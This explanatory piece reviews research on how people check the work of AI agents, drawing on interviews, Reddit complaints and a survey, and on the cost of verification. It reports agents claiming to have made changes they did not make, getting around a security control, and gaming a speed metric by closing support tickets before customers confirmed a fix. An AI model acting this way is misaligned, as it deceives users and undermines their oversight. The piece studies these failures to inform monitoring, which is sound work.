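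Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked its work less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake and when the AI had been doing well. One started out examining the AI's work and stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Much of this is sensible, and it is roughly the best strategy in Huang and colleagues' model when errors are rare or do little harm. But some users didn't notice they had stopped checking until something went wrong. One became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

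The interviews also suggest a problem with paying for checking. Users described approving actions and sending follow-up requests without thinking about what the agent was doing. An employer who rewards visible activity may therefore get more approvals and requests without catching more errors.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected complaints about agents from 163,487 Reddit posts, mostly in communities of programmers. They looked for cases where an agent handled a task in a way the user hadn't wanted, and left out cases where it wasn't capable enough. A language model found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts. In the most common type, 15.4% of failures, the agent kept running without making progress. In another 10.3%, the agent reported doing something it had not done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after claiming to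 have updated it.

People post about what annoys or surprises them, so these shares don't measure how often agents fail. To get closer to that, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. When first asked to recall a failure, only 36 described a specific one. But when they read short scenarios, each of the 23 kinds of failure was familiar from experience to at least one of them. A lead who asks her staff whether the agent has failed will therefore hear about only a fraction of the cases.

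The kinds of failure that participants rated as most serious, such as an agent getting around a security control, were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. This could be a real pattern, or it could reflect which failures participants had experienced. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had only read about it, so rare failures would tend to look both more serious and harder to notice. Participants also couldn't report experiencing failures they never noticed.

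Users who had experienced a failure were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned that most failures are manageable, or users driven away by failures may no longer use agents enough to qualify for the survey. The most common remedy, 36% of those proposed, was to give the agent better instructions. When the agent had misreported its work, people turned to checking the work by hand. One participant now reads the code changes before accepting them instead of trusting the agent's summary.

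This kind of checking can use up the time that delegation saves. One Reddit user wrote that supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the work. In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker who catches half the errors of an AI that is right 65% of the time has to redo 17.5% of the tasks. Delegation therefore saves her effort only if checking a task takes less than 82.5% of the effort of doing it. That is easy with a short reply and much harder with a long program she didn't write.

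*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes reducing what people have to check. It tests whether a monitoring program can pick out the few decisions in a long task that the user should verify, using cases where users later gave feedback on the agent's work. Mittal and colleagues similarly suggest showing users evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots, because the agent's own account may be wrong. A monitor also has a success rate, and users will probably pay less attention than before to any decision it fails to flag.

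Failures that surface late also distort the estimate of *a*. Another Reddit user described a support-ticket agent that the company judged on speed. It learned to mark tickets as resolved before customers confirmed that their problem was fixed. Suppose an agent closes 100 tickets and 75 look resolved that evening, but ten of those 75 customers write back within a week with the same problem. Its success rate is 65%, not 75%. If the staff resolve 70%, a lead who grades replies the same day will send every ticket to the agent, while one who waits a week will leave them with the staff.
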